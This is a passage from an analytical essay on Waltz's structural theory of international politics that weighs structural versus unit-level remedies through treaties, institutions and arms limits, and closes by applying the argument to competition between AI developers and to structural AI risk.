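Recent work has also questioned why people are reluctant to fight democracies. Earlier survey experiments by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that people in democracies were less willing to attack another democracy, partly because they thought it morally wrong. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that people who read about a democracy imagine a mostly white country and are reluctant to attack it for that reason. Tomz and Weeks returned to the question in 2026.

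*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) uses this dispute to illustrate a general difficulty. In these experiments, people read about a country that is close to developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support military action. Suppose the effect of democracy shrinks once the description also gives the country's racial make-up. The smaller effect doesn't show whether readers had been guessing race from democracy, as Rathbun and colleagues think, or whether democracy matters more for some racial groups than for others.

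Rathbun and colleagues also measured which words tend to occur in similar contexts. Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, criticised that part of their work and replaced the method, but got results that at least partly agreed with theirs. *The Ideological Peace*, a preprint, reports four survey experiments in two countries. People in democracies were especially unwilling to fight a state that was both democratic and on their own side of the left-right divide.

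These experiments measure opinions about imaginary crises, and governments do not always follow opinion. But they suggest that a state's attributes can matter because of how they compare with the other side's. If so, a state can't make itself safer simply by adopting a better constitution, because the effect depends on who is judging it.

### From peaceful pairs to a peaceful system

A 1989 study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali examined disputes from 1816 to 1976 at the level of single states, pairs of states and the whole international system. According to the Democracy Action Lab's summary, democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes. Pairs of democracies rarely went to war, but democracies did start conflicts with non-democracies. When a larger share of pairs consisted of two democracies, the world had more conflicts but fewer wars, and a smaller share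 of disputes became wars.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why a strong effect on pairs can have little effect on the whole. Ten states form 45 pairs.

| Democracies among ten states | Pairs of two democracies | Mixed pairs | Pairs of two non-democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The first state to become democratic creates no democratic pairs, the second creates one, and the tenth creates nine. Even when half the states are democratic, only 22 per cent of the pairs are. As more states become democratic, the number of mixed pairs rises and then falls. If mixed pairs quarrel more than others, the first few conversions could make the world less peaceful, and the last few could make it much more peaceful. Waltz similarly doubted that the spread of democracy would reduce the total amount of war,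 noting that democracies sometimes fight non-democratic states to make them democratic.

The table assumes that each kind of pair behaves the same regardless of how many democracies there are. In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett found instead that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. They were responding to a claim that peace between democracies had weakened as democracy became more common. If they are right, late conversions to democracy matter even more than the table suggests.

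Skyler Cranmer and colleagues studied the system directly, treating 52 years of ties among states as overlapping networks of trade, shared membership of international organisations and joint democracy. They measured how far these networks divided the world into separate clusters, and found that more division went with more conflict. According to PsyPost's *Sorry Kant study shows democratic peace does not prevent international conflict*, their model predicted conflict five and even ten years ahead better than any existing model. Trade and shared organisations contributed most, and joint democracy contributed little. Because the study measured conflict in the world as a whole, it can't show that two democracies are as likely to fight as any other pair, so it doesn't support the news report's suggestion that there may be no democratic peace. It is better evidence for Waltz's narrower claim that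 a change which matters between two states may not matter much for the system.

### Does power tend towards balance?

Waltz's main prediction about the system is that states will balance against very strong ones, by arming or forming alliances, so that no state comes to dominate. Most of the evidence for this had come from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for balancing elsewhere, in eight case studies covering more than two thousand years. *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the research at greater length, with chapters on ancient India and China, Rome, and the Americas before and after European conquest.

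Threatened states often tried to balance, but the systems showed no general tendency to end up balanced. Two of the cases, the China of the warring states and the India of Kautilya, are awkward for Waltz because he had used them as examples of recurrence. The rulers' methods did recur, but both systems ended up dominated by one state. Qin, or Ch'in, had conquered all its rivals in China by 221 BC, and the Maurya empire took over most of the Indian subcontinent.

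Balancing failed partly because each threatened state preferred to leave the fighting to others, as in Schelling's many-person prisoner's dilemma, and partly because states could not always tell which of several rivals would prove the most dangerous. The ability to govern conquered land also mattered, because a conqueror that could tax and recruit the people it had defeated used each victory to win the next. Qin, for example, had reorganised in the fourth century BC, registering households for tax and military service and rewarding soldiers for success in battle.

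Qin's case counts against the claim that the attributes of particular states can't alter the system. Its reforms were internal, and they helped to replace anarchy with an empire, the largest structural change possible in Waltz's theory. But Qin changed the system by becoming better at conquest, so its example is not evidence that a state can change the system through restraint. Some of its victims might have survived if they had copied its methods sooner, as Waltz's account of competition implies they should have.

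Eight case studies can refute a universal law more easily than they can establish what usually happens. The results also depend on where one draws the boundary of a system, since an empire that dominates one region may be one of several rivals in a larger one. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* reviews four books on the subject and concludes that strong versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence. A weak version can, but only if it separates Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about outcomes. Anarchy may push states to care about relative power without producing a balance.

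### Influence in both directions

Most of these studies ask either how states affect the system or how the system affects states. Bear Braumoeller built a model of both and, in *System, process, and evidence* (2013), tested it on Europe from 1815 to 1991. In the model, people in each great power have a view of how the world should be arranged. The further the actual arrangement is from that view, and the more they care about it, the more active their government becomes. The government then moves the arrangement towards what it wants, in proportion to its capabilities. The new arrangement makes some states more satisfied and others less, and the process begins again.

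A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this implies for a change in one state. Suppose a number from 0 to 10 describes how liberal Europe's governments are on average. Five great powers care equally about this number, and one of them, A, is three times as strong as each of the others. A and three of the others want the number to be 3, while the fifth power, B, wants it to be 9. The number settles at the average of what the five states want, with A counted three times.

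| What changes | Where the number settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 |
| One small power comes to want 9 | 4.7 |
| A comes to want 9 | 6.4 |
| B still wants 9 but stops acting | 3.0 |

Any change in a state's aims, however small, affects the outcome, and a change in a strong state's aims affects it most. But a state that keeps its aims and stops competing moves the outcome further from what it wants, because the other states keep competing. This resembles the case against unilateral restraint, but the reason is different, because in the model the state loses influence even if no other state takes advantage of it.

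To test the full model, Braumoeller asked diplomatic historians to rate what each great power wanted and how active it was. He measured power with figures such as military spending and numbers of soldiers, and ideology with scores of how democratic the region's governments were. He then jointly estimated the influence of states on structure and of structure on states.

In *Systemic Theory and International Relations*, Braumoeller found that the activity of the great powers affected the distribution of power in the nineteenth century, between the world wars and, more weakly, during the Cold War. It also affected the distribution of ideology in the two later periods, but not clearly in the nineteenth century. Structure in turn had a statistically significant effect on every great power he tested except the United States during the Cold War. In all three periods, a model with only power or only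 ideology fitted the data significantly worse than one with both.

These tests show that influence ran both ways, but not how strong it was. They count against Waltz's decision to leave ideology out of structure. They don't show that one state can transform the system, because the distributions in the model depend on what all the great powers do. William Thompson suspected, in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 13* (Wohlforth, Cairo and colleagues, 2015), that the standard measures of power understate the differences between great powers, which would make ideology look more important than it was. The historians Braumoeller surveyed also knew how each period had ended, which may have affected their ratings.

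Braumoeller then looked for moments that would separate the effect of a state's character from the effect of structure. Braumoeller (2013) explains in *Systems in historic perspective* that an actor sometimes changes before the structure does. Other states should react during that interval if they respond to the actor's character, but wait for the structure to change if they respond to structure.

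Braumoeller argues that the United States waited at the end of the Cold War. Phil Arena found this persuasive in his *Review of Braumoeller's The Great Powers and the International System* (Duck of Minerva, 2013). Arena had accepted Kydd's view that costly Soviet concessions won American trust, but thought it hard to reconcile with how little American policy changed in response to large Soviet cuts.

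There are reasons for caution. Bush had only just taken office when he proposed limiting troops, and the communist governments had not yet fallen. Michael Cairo objected in the roundtable that Braumoeller had paid too little attention to Bush's worldview, and Braumoeller replied that he had no good defence. The missing statistical result for the United States concerns the same period. Finally, part of the structural change was the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. Braumoeller counts that as structural because it altered the distribution of ideology, but by Waltz's definition the structure was still bipolar.

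The American response to Nazi Germany raises a similar difficulty. Braumoeller argued that the United States became much more active in 1940 because the fall of France changed the distribution of power in Europe, and opinion polls show more support for helping Britain afterwards. Thompson answered that President Roosevelt was ahead of public opinion, and that the United States fully entered the European war only after Germany declared war on it in December 1941. Braumoeller replied that opinion and policy had moved roughly in parallel.

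In *Systemic Politics and the Origins of Great Power Conflict* (2008), Braumoeller used levels of activity predicted by an earlier version of the model to compare two explanations of conflict between great powers. If states provoke each other into fighting, conflict should follow when both are very active. If states fight because one fails to deter the other, conflict should follow when one is much more active than its rival. He found support for both explanations, but more for the second. A state that reduces its own activity may therefore make mutual provocation less likely but an attack by its rival more likely. States in these rivalries did not choose restraint at random, so the evidence cannot show what would have happened if a particular state had held back.

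## What counts as structural change, and is it the only remedy?

If one state's restraint may tempt its rival to attack, a reformer has to look beyond the conduct of individual states for a remedy. Writing about Sunday trading, Waltz said that only a structural change can remedy a strong structural effect. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a structural change, and he used the term more loosely for shops than when he defined it for states.

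### A narrow reading and a broad one

According to chapter 5 of *Theory of International Politics*, the structure of an anarchic system changes only if the states come under a common government or capabilities shift so far that the number of great powers changes. Treaties, alliances, international organisations and new weapons all belong to the states or to their dealings with one another. In chapter 6, however, the shopkeepers get their free Sunday from a rule on opening hours. Waltz treated a rule that binds everyone as enough, even though it leaves the number and size of the shops unchanged and creates no new government.

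On the narrow reading, the claim that structural change is the only remedy is bold and easy to test. It is false if states have ever used a treaty or an institution to escape a strong structural effect while anarchy and the number of great powers stayed the same. On the broad reading, a treaty can itself be a structural change, so such a case would not refute the claim. But people may then call any arrangement structural once it has succeeded, which would make the claim true by definition and no help in choosing what to try.

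| Candidate remedy | Structural on the narrow reading? | Structural on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers replace several | Yes | Yes |
| World government | Yes | Yes |
| Institutions that inform and inspect | No | Only if their rules bind everyone |
| Weapons that favour the defender | No | No |
| A treaty that makes joining pay | No | Yes, once everyone has joined |

Waltz later changed his criterion for system change again. In 1979 he had written that a new distribution of capabilities changes the system. In 2000 he separated changes "of" the system from changes "in" it, and put shifts in polarity in the second group, along with nuclear weapons. Both had large effects, he wrote, but neither transformed international politics, because states still had to look after themselves. The distinction helped him answer people who thought realism obsolete. It also leaves the end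 of anarchy as the only change that would transform the system.

One way out of the dilemma is to define structural change before looking at results. Suppose a change is structural if it alters what an actor gains or loses by each choice, given what the others choose, without altering what the actor cares about. A law with fines is structural by this definition, but a speech that calms depositors is not, since the bank's contract and investments stay the same. The claim that structural change is the only remedy can then be tested, and bank runs that end when confidence returns show that it is false for assurance games. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the claim is almost a theorem, because selfish players will arm until something changes the payoffs.

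### From several great powers to two

Waltz's best example of a structural remedy was Western Europe after 1945. As long as Britain, France, Germany and Italy were great powers, each had to consider who would gain more from any joint project, because that country might turn its advantage into military force. Then the United States and the Soviet Union became more powerful than any of them. The Western Europeans no longer decided questions of war and peace on their continent, and the United States protected them. They could accept unequal gains from cooperation because a partner's extra wealth no longer threatened them. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the three Low Countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries, the basis of any arms programme, under a common authority.

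The mechanism is plausible and the timing fits, but American troops, nuclear weapons, democratic governments and the memory of two ruinous wars all arrived within a few years of the change in polarity. The end of bipolarity in 1991 might have separated these causes, since the Western Europeans did not go back to arming against one another. But Waltz noted that a dominant power may suppress balancing among the states it protects, and he quoted a European diplomat: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." Because the United States stayed in Europe, his account is consistent with this outcome, and a clean test would require the Americans to leave.

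The shift from multipolarity to bipolarity also did less for the world than for Western Europe. Rivalry among the old great powers gave way to rivalry between the superpowers, whose armies faced each other across Germany for forty years. A reformer could not have recommended the shift beforehand, because it came about through the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, Ruggie's review of Waltz's book, notes that in Waltz's account this was the only modern war to turn a multipolar system into a bipolar one.

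### A government above the states

A world government would count as structural change under any definition, because it would end anarchy. Waltz thought that trying to create one would make matters worse, and he called the prospect "an invitation to prepare for world civil war." He argued that a central agency could manage states only if it could protect them from one another, and that it would have to get the means to do so from those same states. The stronger the agency became, the more each state would lose if a rival captured it, and the harder they would all fight to control it.

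The American political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), answered that Waltz had left out a third possibility between anarchy, in which nobody restrains states, and hierarchy, in which a ruler does. In what Deudney called negarchy, the members restrain both one another and the centre. His main case was the United States between the adoption of its constitution and 1861. The member states kept their own militias, the federal army was tiny at first, and several branches of government shared control of it, so capturing the centre was worth less than Waltz assumed. Deudney also thought that people need such a union over a larger area as weapons reach farther, and that nuclear weapons have extended that area to the whole planet. He wanted mutual limits on those weapons rather than a world army.

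The American union kept the peace among its members for about seventy years, then fought a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, so both Deudney and Waltz can cite it as evidence. The thirteen original states had just fought a war on the same side and shared a language and a legal tradition, none of which is true of the nuclear powers.

Wendt went further than Deudney in a 2003 article, arguing that a world state is inevitable. He argued that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when others refuse. A great power can ignore the demands of weak states while wars do little damage, but this becomes too dangerous as weapons spread and grow more destructive. Wendt thought this danger would lead states towards a common authority over the use of force, perhaps within one or two centuries, and that they could keep their own governments and even their armies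 under it. He thought a world empire imposed by conquest would not last, because it would deny its subjects this recognition.

Wendt gives a reason for change, while Waltz described only an obstacle to it. But the long-run tendency Wendt describes is hard to test, and a nuclear war could interrupt it. His argument is also no guide to what a government should do in the next ten years.

### Institutions that inform and inspect

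Some theorists accept anarchy and ask what states can do about it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), started from the fact that rivals meet repeatedly. He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, which starts each game by cooperating, won both of his tournaments, although it can never outscore the opponent it is playing.

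We can use the earlier prisoner's dilemma table to see why repetition helps, if we treat its ranks as amounts. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Two states that always hold back can expect 3 a round for an average of five rounds, or 15 each. A state that arms secretly gets 4 a round until its rival notices, after which both arm permanently and each gets 2 a round.

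| Rounds before the rival notices | What the cheat can expect | What an honest state can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 15 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 15 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 15 |

A state gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for four rounds or more. An institution that sends inspectors can therefore keep two selfish states honest even if it cannot punish anyone, because the victim punishes the cheater. This also helps to explain how the Soviet Union could break the germ-weapons ban, which had no inspectors, for almost two decades.

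Keohane built a theory of institutions on this kind of reasoning in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that states create institutions because they make agreements easier to reach, supply information about who is complying, and link many issues so that a reputation for cheating is more damaging. One of his cases, the International Energy Agency, which Western oil importers founded in 1974, closely resembles Waltz's example of hoarding. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, companies and governments rushed to fill their tanks, and the price more than doubled even though world oil production did not fall that year. When Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, the agency's members agreed to use their stocks and discourage panic buying, and the price rose much less and soon eased. Keohane gave the agency some of the credit, though stocks were also much fuller in 1980 and demand was falling.

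Mearsheimer replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95) that oil and trade are the easy cases for cooperation. A state cheated by a trading partner loses money, but one cheated by a military rival may lose a war before it can retaliate. The calculation above assumes that the victim survives to the next round. He added that states worry about who gains more, as the Western Europeans did before 1945, so they may refuse an agreement that would benefit both sides.

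Waltz thought NATO showed how little institutions do by themselves. He had expected the alliance to dwindle after the Cold War, but it grew. Most of the 2,640 officials at its headquarters in 1993 presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but he thought NATO survived because the United States found it useful for directing European policy. The two alliances that fought in 1914 had hardly any institutions but lasted because their members faced a pressing threat. The United States abandoned the rules of the postwar monetary system in 1971, when the system stopped serving American interests.

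Keohane and Lisa Martin asked why powerful states would invest in institutions that made no difference. Waltz answered that they do so to serve their own interests. This concedes more than he seems to have intended, because an institution can serve an interest only if it changes something. His point about where institutions come from is stronger. If they appear only where the strongest states want them, they may be least available in the rivalries where they would help most.

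### Weapons that favour the defender

Jervis's 1978 article implies a remedy that needs no agreement between states. If defence has the advantage, a state can match its neighbour's preparations while spending less, so an arms race slows and stops. Suppose that each of two states wants 10 divisions for other purposes plus half as many as its neighbour has. Their forces settle at 20 divisions each. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 100 each, and if each state wants to match its neighbour fully, the race has no limit. The states have the same aims in all three cases, and only the amount of force a defender needs changes.

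The strongest case is the nuclear missile that an enemy cannot find and destroy. A state that can retaliate after any attack is safe in much the same way as one with perfect defences, even though its missiles can't stop the attack, and it doesn't need to match its rival's numbers. Waltz wrote that China had at most seven missiles able to reach almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that the United States would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego in the hope of destroying all the missiles on the ground.

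Waltz's own account creates a difficulty for him. He classed nuclear weapons as a change in the units and credited them with making great-power war much less likely, so at least on the narrow reading, something other than structural change has been a remedy.

The remedy was incomplete, however. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, far more than either needed to retaliate. The arms race continued after the reason for matching numbers had gone, because planners on both sides feared a first strike, wanted to be able to destroy the other's missiles, or thought that allies would count warheads. Governments also misjudge whether technology favours attack or defence. In 1914 most European general staffs believed that it favoured attack, and their soldiers then died by the million in a war of machine guns and trenches.

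Jervis's second condition, that defensive forces look different from offensive ones, lets a single state reassure its neighbour by buying fortifications, mines and short-range aircraft instead of tanks and bombers. If these protect it just as well, it loses no security and so escapes the penalty that Waltz expected lone reformers to suffer. This is harder for a state that has promised to defend a distant ally, because it needs forces that can travel, and these look offensive to other states.

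### Treaties that make joining pay

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett asked why some treaties change what states do while others only record what states would have done anyway. He argued that because no one can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, the treaty has to make states better off as members than as non-members.

His leading example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so staying out looked attractive. Negotiators changed this incentive in two ways. They required members to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with non-members. They also agreed that the treaty would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world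 consumption, had ratified it.

The trade ban turned the ozone problem into something like the trading club described earlier, in which five members of ten were enough to bring in the rest. As the club grows, a country that stays out goes from losing little of its market to losing most of it. The ratification rule protected the first countries to join from bearing the costs until enough others had signed. In 1990 the members added a fund to help poorer countries pay, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The protocol now covers every member of the United Nations.

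The Montreal Protocol succeeded under anarchy and without any change in the number of great powers, so it counts against the narrow reading. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the problem was. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and gain it about $1,370 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country made cuts. The United States, the largest consumer, was therefore like the merged actor in Schelling's model that is big enough to cooperate alone. Chemical companies also found substitutes sooner than many had expected. Barrett himself doubted that the same design would work easily for climate change, because making almost any traded product emits some carbon dioxide and a ban would be hard to apply. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no comparable penalty. The United States never ratified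 it, and Canada withdrew.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Arms are a harder test than CFCs, because a state that complies while others cheat may endanger its security as well as lose money. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, many of them still under construction. He then named the ships that Britain and Japan should scrap in return, which brought the total to 66. The offer was public and specific, but it was conditional, like Churchill's proposal for a naval holiday.

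The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not begin building new capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This shifted the advantage towards defence, as Jervis would have recommended, by making it harder for the American and Japanese navies to fight near each other's home waters. The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships are too big to hide.

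Conditions favoured an agreement. Japan was spending about a third of its government's budget on its navy, Britain was in debt, and Congress did not want to pay for the American programme. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew how low a ratio its government would accept. Even so, the same five powers would probably have kept building for some years without an agreement, and the narrow reading of structural change excludes the agreement that stopped them.

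The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so the navies kept competing in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the permitted weight, which is much harder to see from outside than the number of ships. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and as the armed forces gained power over the government in Tokyo, support for the limits collapsed. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later.

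The Washington treaty lasted nearly fifteen years and ended largely because of a change inside one of its members, although Waltz could say that it was bound to end, since a treaty under anarchy lasts only as long as its members want it. It also lacked the trade penalties that Barrett admired in the Montreal Protocol. A state that left faced no penalty except that its rivals could build warships again, and by 1934 Japan's naval leaders were willing to accept that.

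### Can the theory explain change at all?

In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, Ruggie objected that Waltz's theory could explain why the international system continued but not how it might change into a different one.

His evidence was the change from medieval to modern Europe. In the Middle Ages nobody ruled the whole continent, so by Waltz's definition it was an anarchy, as it is now. But rights of government overlapped. A king of France might write on the same day to the count of Flanders, who was his vassal, and to the count of Luxembourg, who was a prince of the German Empire but also received a yearly pension from the French crown. Cities, trading leagues and even universities could send ambassadors. Modern states, by contrast, each claim sole authority within their borders. This was hardly a change in the distribution of capabilities, so it doesn't count as structural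 change under Waltz's definition.

Ruggie traced the omission to the second element of structure, the functions of the units, which Waltz had dropped. He thought the important question was on what basis the units are separate. Medieval rulers held land conditionally, and several people often had rights to the same estate. Modern states, by contrast, exclude one another from their territory much as owners of private property do.

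Ruggie also thought that Waltz had left out a cause of change. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, on whom Waltz drew, believed that societies are transformed when dealings among their members become more numerous, faster and more varied, a condition he called dynamic density. Ruggie cited the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who attributed the rise of modern property rights to population growth, wider markets and the need for larger units to provide justice and protection. Waltz treated these as unit-level processes, which the structure affects but which do not affect it. Ruggie objected that "structural change itself ultimately has no source other than unit-level processes."

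In his 1986 reply, Waltz largely agreed. He wrote that changes of system begin in the parts, and that structures work through selection to keep the system as it is. He did not want to include dynamic density or property rights in the definition, because it would then contain many facts about states and the theory would no longer separate the effects of structure from other effects.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory but a poor defence of the claim about remedies. A theory can explain the effects of a structure without explaining who could change it, but anyone who says that only structural change will help has to consider who could bring it about. The end of bipolarity illustrates the problem. Ruggie reported in 1983 that Waltz considered bipolarity "robust" and thought only a united Europe might end it in the foreseeable future. It ended eight years later because the Soviet Union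 broke up, after reforms that its own leader had begun.

### Who would change the structure?

If only structural change can help, some actors have to bring it about, and they live under the structure that is supposed to make their efforts fail. Every state would benefit from a rule against arming, but each would like the others to do the work of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing it. States therefore face the same dilemma in creating the rule as they do in deciding whether to arm. Frederick the Great made the point about an early plan for perpetual peace by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre. He called the plan most practicable and, according to Keohane, added that it lacked only "the consent of Europe and a few similar trifles."

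But it is easier for a state to agree to a rule that binds everyone than to follow that rule alone. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state can promise to disarm on condition that its rivals do too, and it loses nothing if they refuse. It is still hard for states to agree on how to divide the burden, as Churchill found in 1913, and to keep their promises afterwards.

The American constitution of 1787 shows that states can sometimes get past both difficulties. It would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had ratified, so no state had to give up powers to a union that might not form. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, the last state still outside the union, and within two weeks Rhode Island voted to join by 34 to 32. The Montreal Protocol used the same methods, but in the American case they produced a new ordering principle, which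 is a structural change even on the strictest reading.

Structures also change when nobody intends it, as Europe's did in 1945. A very strong state can sometimes supply a rule by itself. Waltz thought that the great powers are more likely to act for the sake of the system when they are few and far stronger than the rest, because they then receive more of the benefit. He also thought that such concentrated power frightens other states into opposing it. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1921, the power of the United States had both effects. The United States could have won the naval race, which allowed Hughes to offer limits and gave Japan reason to accept them, though many Japanese naval officers never forgave the terms.

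## Does competition between AI developers fit the structural argument?

Companies that build AI, like the naval powers of 1921, compete for a lead that each is afraid of losing. The naval powers could limit their battleships only by agreeing among themselves, but a government could impose the same limit on every AI company in its country. This is the main difference between AI developers and Waltz's states. It matters less if that government is afraid of being overtaken by other governments.

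### Companies, and the states behind them

The units in this competition are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like Waltz's states, they all do much the same work, training models on large numbers of specialised chips and selling access to them. There are only a few of them, though analysts count them differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two equal players, the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be taking part.

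American developers share a legislature, courts and regulators, so they are closer to the British supermarkets of the early 1990s than to great powers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that institutions like these can set rules and liabilities that every company knows about and accepts, even if grudgingly. They thought the usual obstacle was that regulators lack resources and expertise. No authority can set such rules for both an American and a Chinese developer, because their governments are under anarchy. A government may also decline to restrain its own companies because it fears that foreign ones would overtake them. In that case, anarchy among states keeps domestic companies racing even though they share a government.

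A developer that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes this as the industry's own objection to restraint. The consequences are milder than those a state may face, because nobody conquers a company that falls behind, and a company with other profitable businesses can survive for years. But Keohane's doubt about selection among states applies less strongly to companies.

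### A race that the least careful team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI works with a probability of 0.4 and causes a disaster with a probability of 0.6.

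Suppose one developer insists on complete safety and its only rival chooses a safety level of 0.4. The careful developer wins only if its capability is more than 0.6 higher. If their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.7, the careful developer scores 0.2 and the rival scores 0.3, so the rival wins and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the careful developer had accepted a safety level of 0.85, it would have scored 0.35 and won, with a 0.15 chance of disaster. A careful company could use this reasoning to justify lowering its safety level slightly to stay ahead. But the rival could respond by lowering its own to 0.3. It would then score 0.4 and win, and the chance of disaster would rise to 0.7.

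Armstrong and colleagues worked out where this process stops. The stopping point depends on enmity, their measure of how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

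For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.6 without being overtaken. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader has a 0.6 chance of a success worth 0.5 to the second team, so the expected value is also 0.3. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety, but it would if the leader were any more careful.

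The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
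| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The model supports Waltz because every team prefers a safe success to a disaster, yet the teams run large risks because of their positions in the race. More teams usually mean more danger, as Waltz thought more great powers did. But reducing enmity, which is a matter of what the teams want, makes the race safer even if nothing else changes. A team with a large enough lead can also be completely safe without losing. The model therefore implies that a developer's lead limits how careful it can be and still win, but not that one developer's choices never matter.

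### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought the word "structural" into discussions of AI risk. Most analysts had divided the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on one person or organisation that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a perspective based on the assumption that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

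Their main example was a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the system had detected the pedestrian early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

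A more cautious team of engineers would have prevented this crash, so individuals can make a difference. The example is better evidence for a claim like Waltz's about war, that pressure makes such accidents more likely without determining which ones happen. Some of the pressure also came from inside the company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean the whole environment of incentives in which people make decisions, which is much broader than Waltz's definition.

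### Processes that run whoever takes part

Critch (2021) went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describing processes that tend to reach the same end no matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them, and it hardly matters who is in front. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats Critch's idea as essentially the same as structural risk.

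Critch illustrated the danger with a story he called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and the goods they supply are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against them. Over time, the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers, and the ending is the same. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

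In all three versions, competition works as a feedback loop that rewards faster producers and removes slower ones. This is Waltz's selection mechanism applied to companies and, in the third version, to the governments that are supposed to control them. Critch concluded that making one AI system safe, or shutting down one company, would not be enough and might even be harder than changing the whole arrangement, just as it can be harder to persuade one member of a group to skip a restaurant than to persuade the whole group not to go. But he thought both kinds of effort were necessary, and he noted that competition has sometimes raised standards in other industries.

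The stories explain Critch's idea but are not evidence that events would follow this course. One reader, who tells everyone they mentor to study the essay, still was not convinced by its assumption of efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much.

A deeper objection is that the ending depends on what the automated companies are trying to achieve. If a company's software faithfully served its owners, the company could compete just as hard and spend its profits on what the owners wanted, presumably including drinking water. Critch would answer that competition favors software that produces more, whether or not it serves anyone. This is plausible if faithful software is slower or more expensive to build, but much less plausible otherwise.

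### When would rivals slow down?

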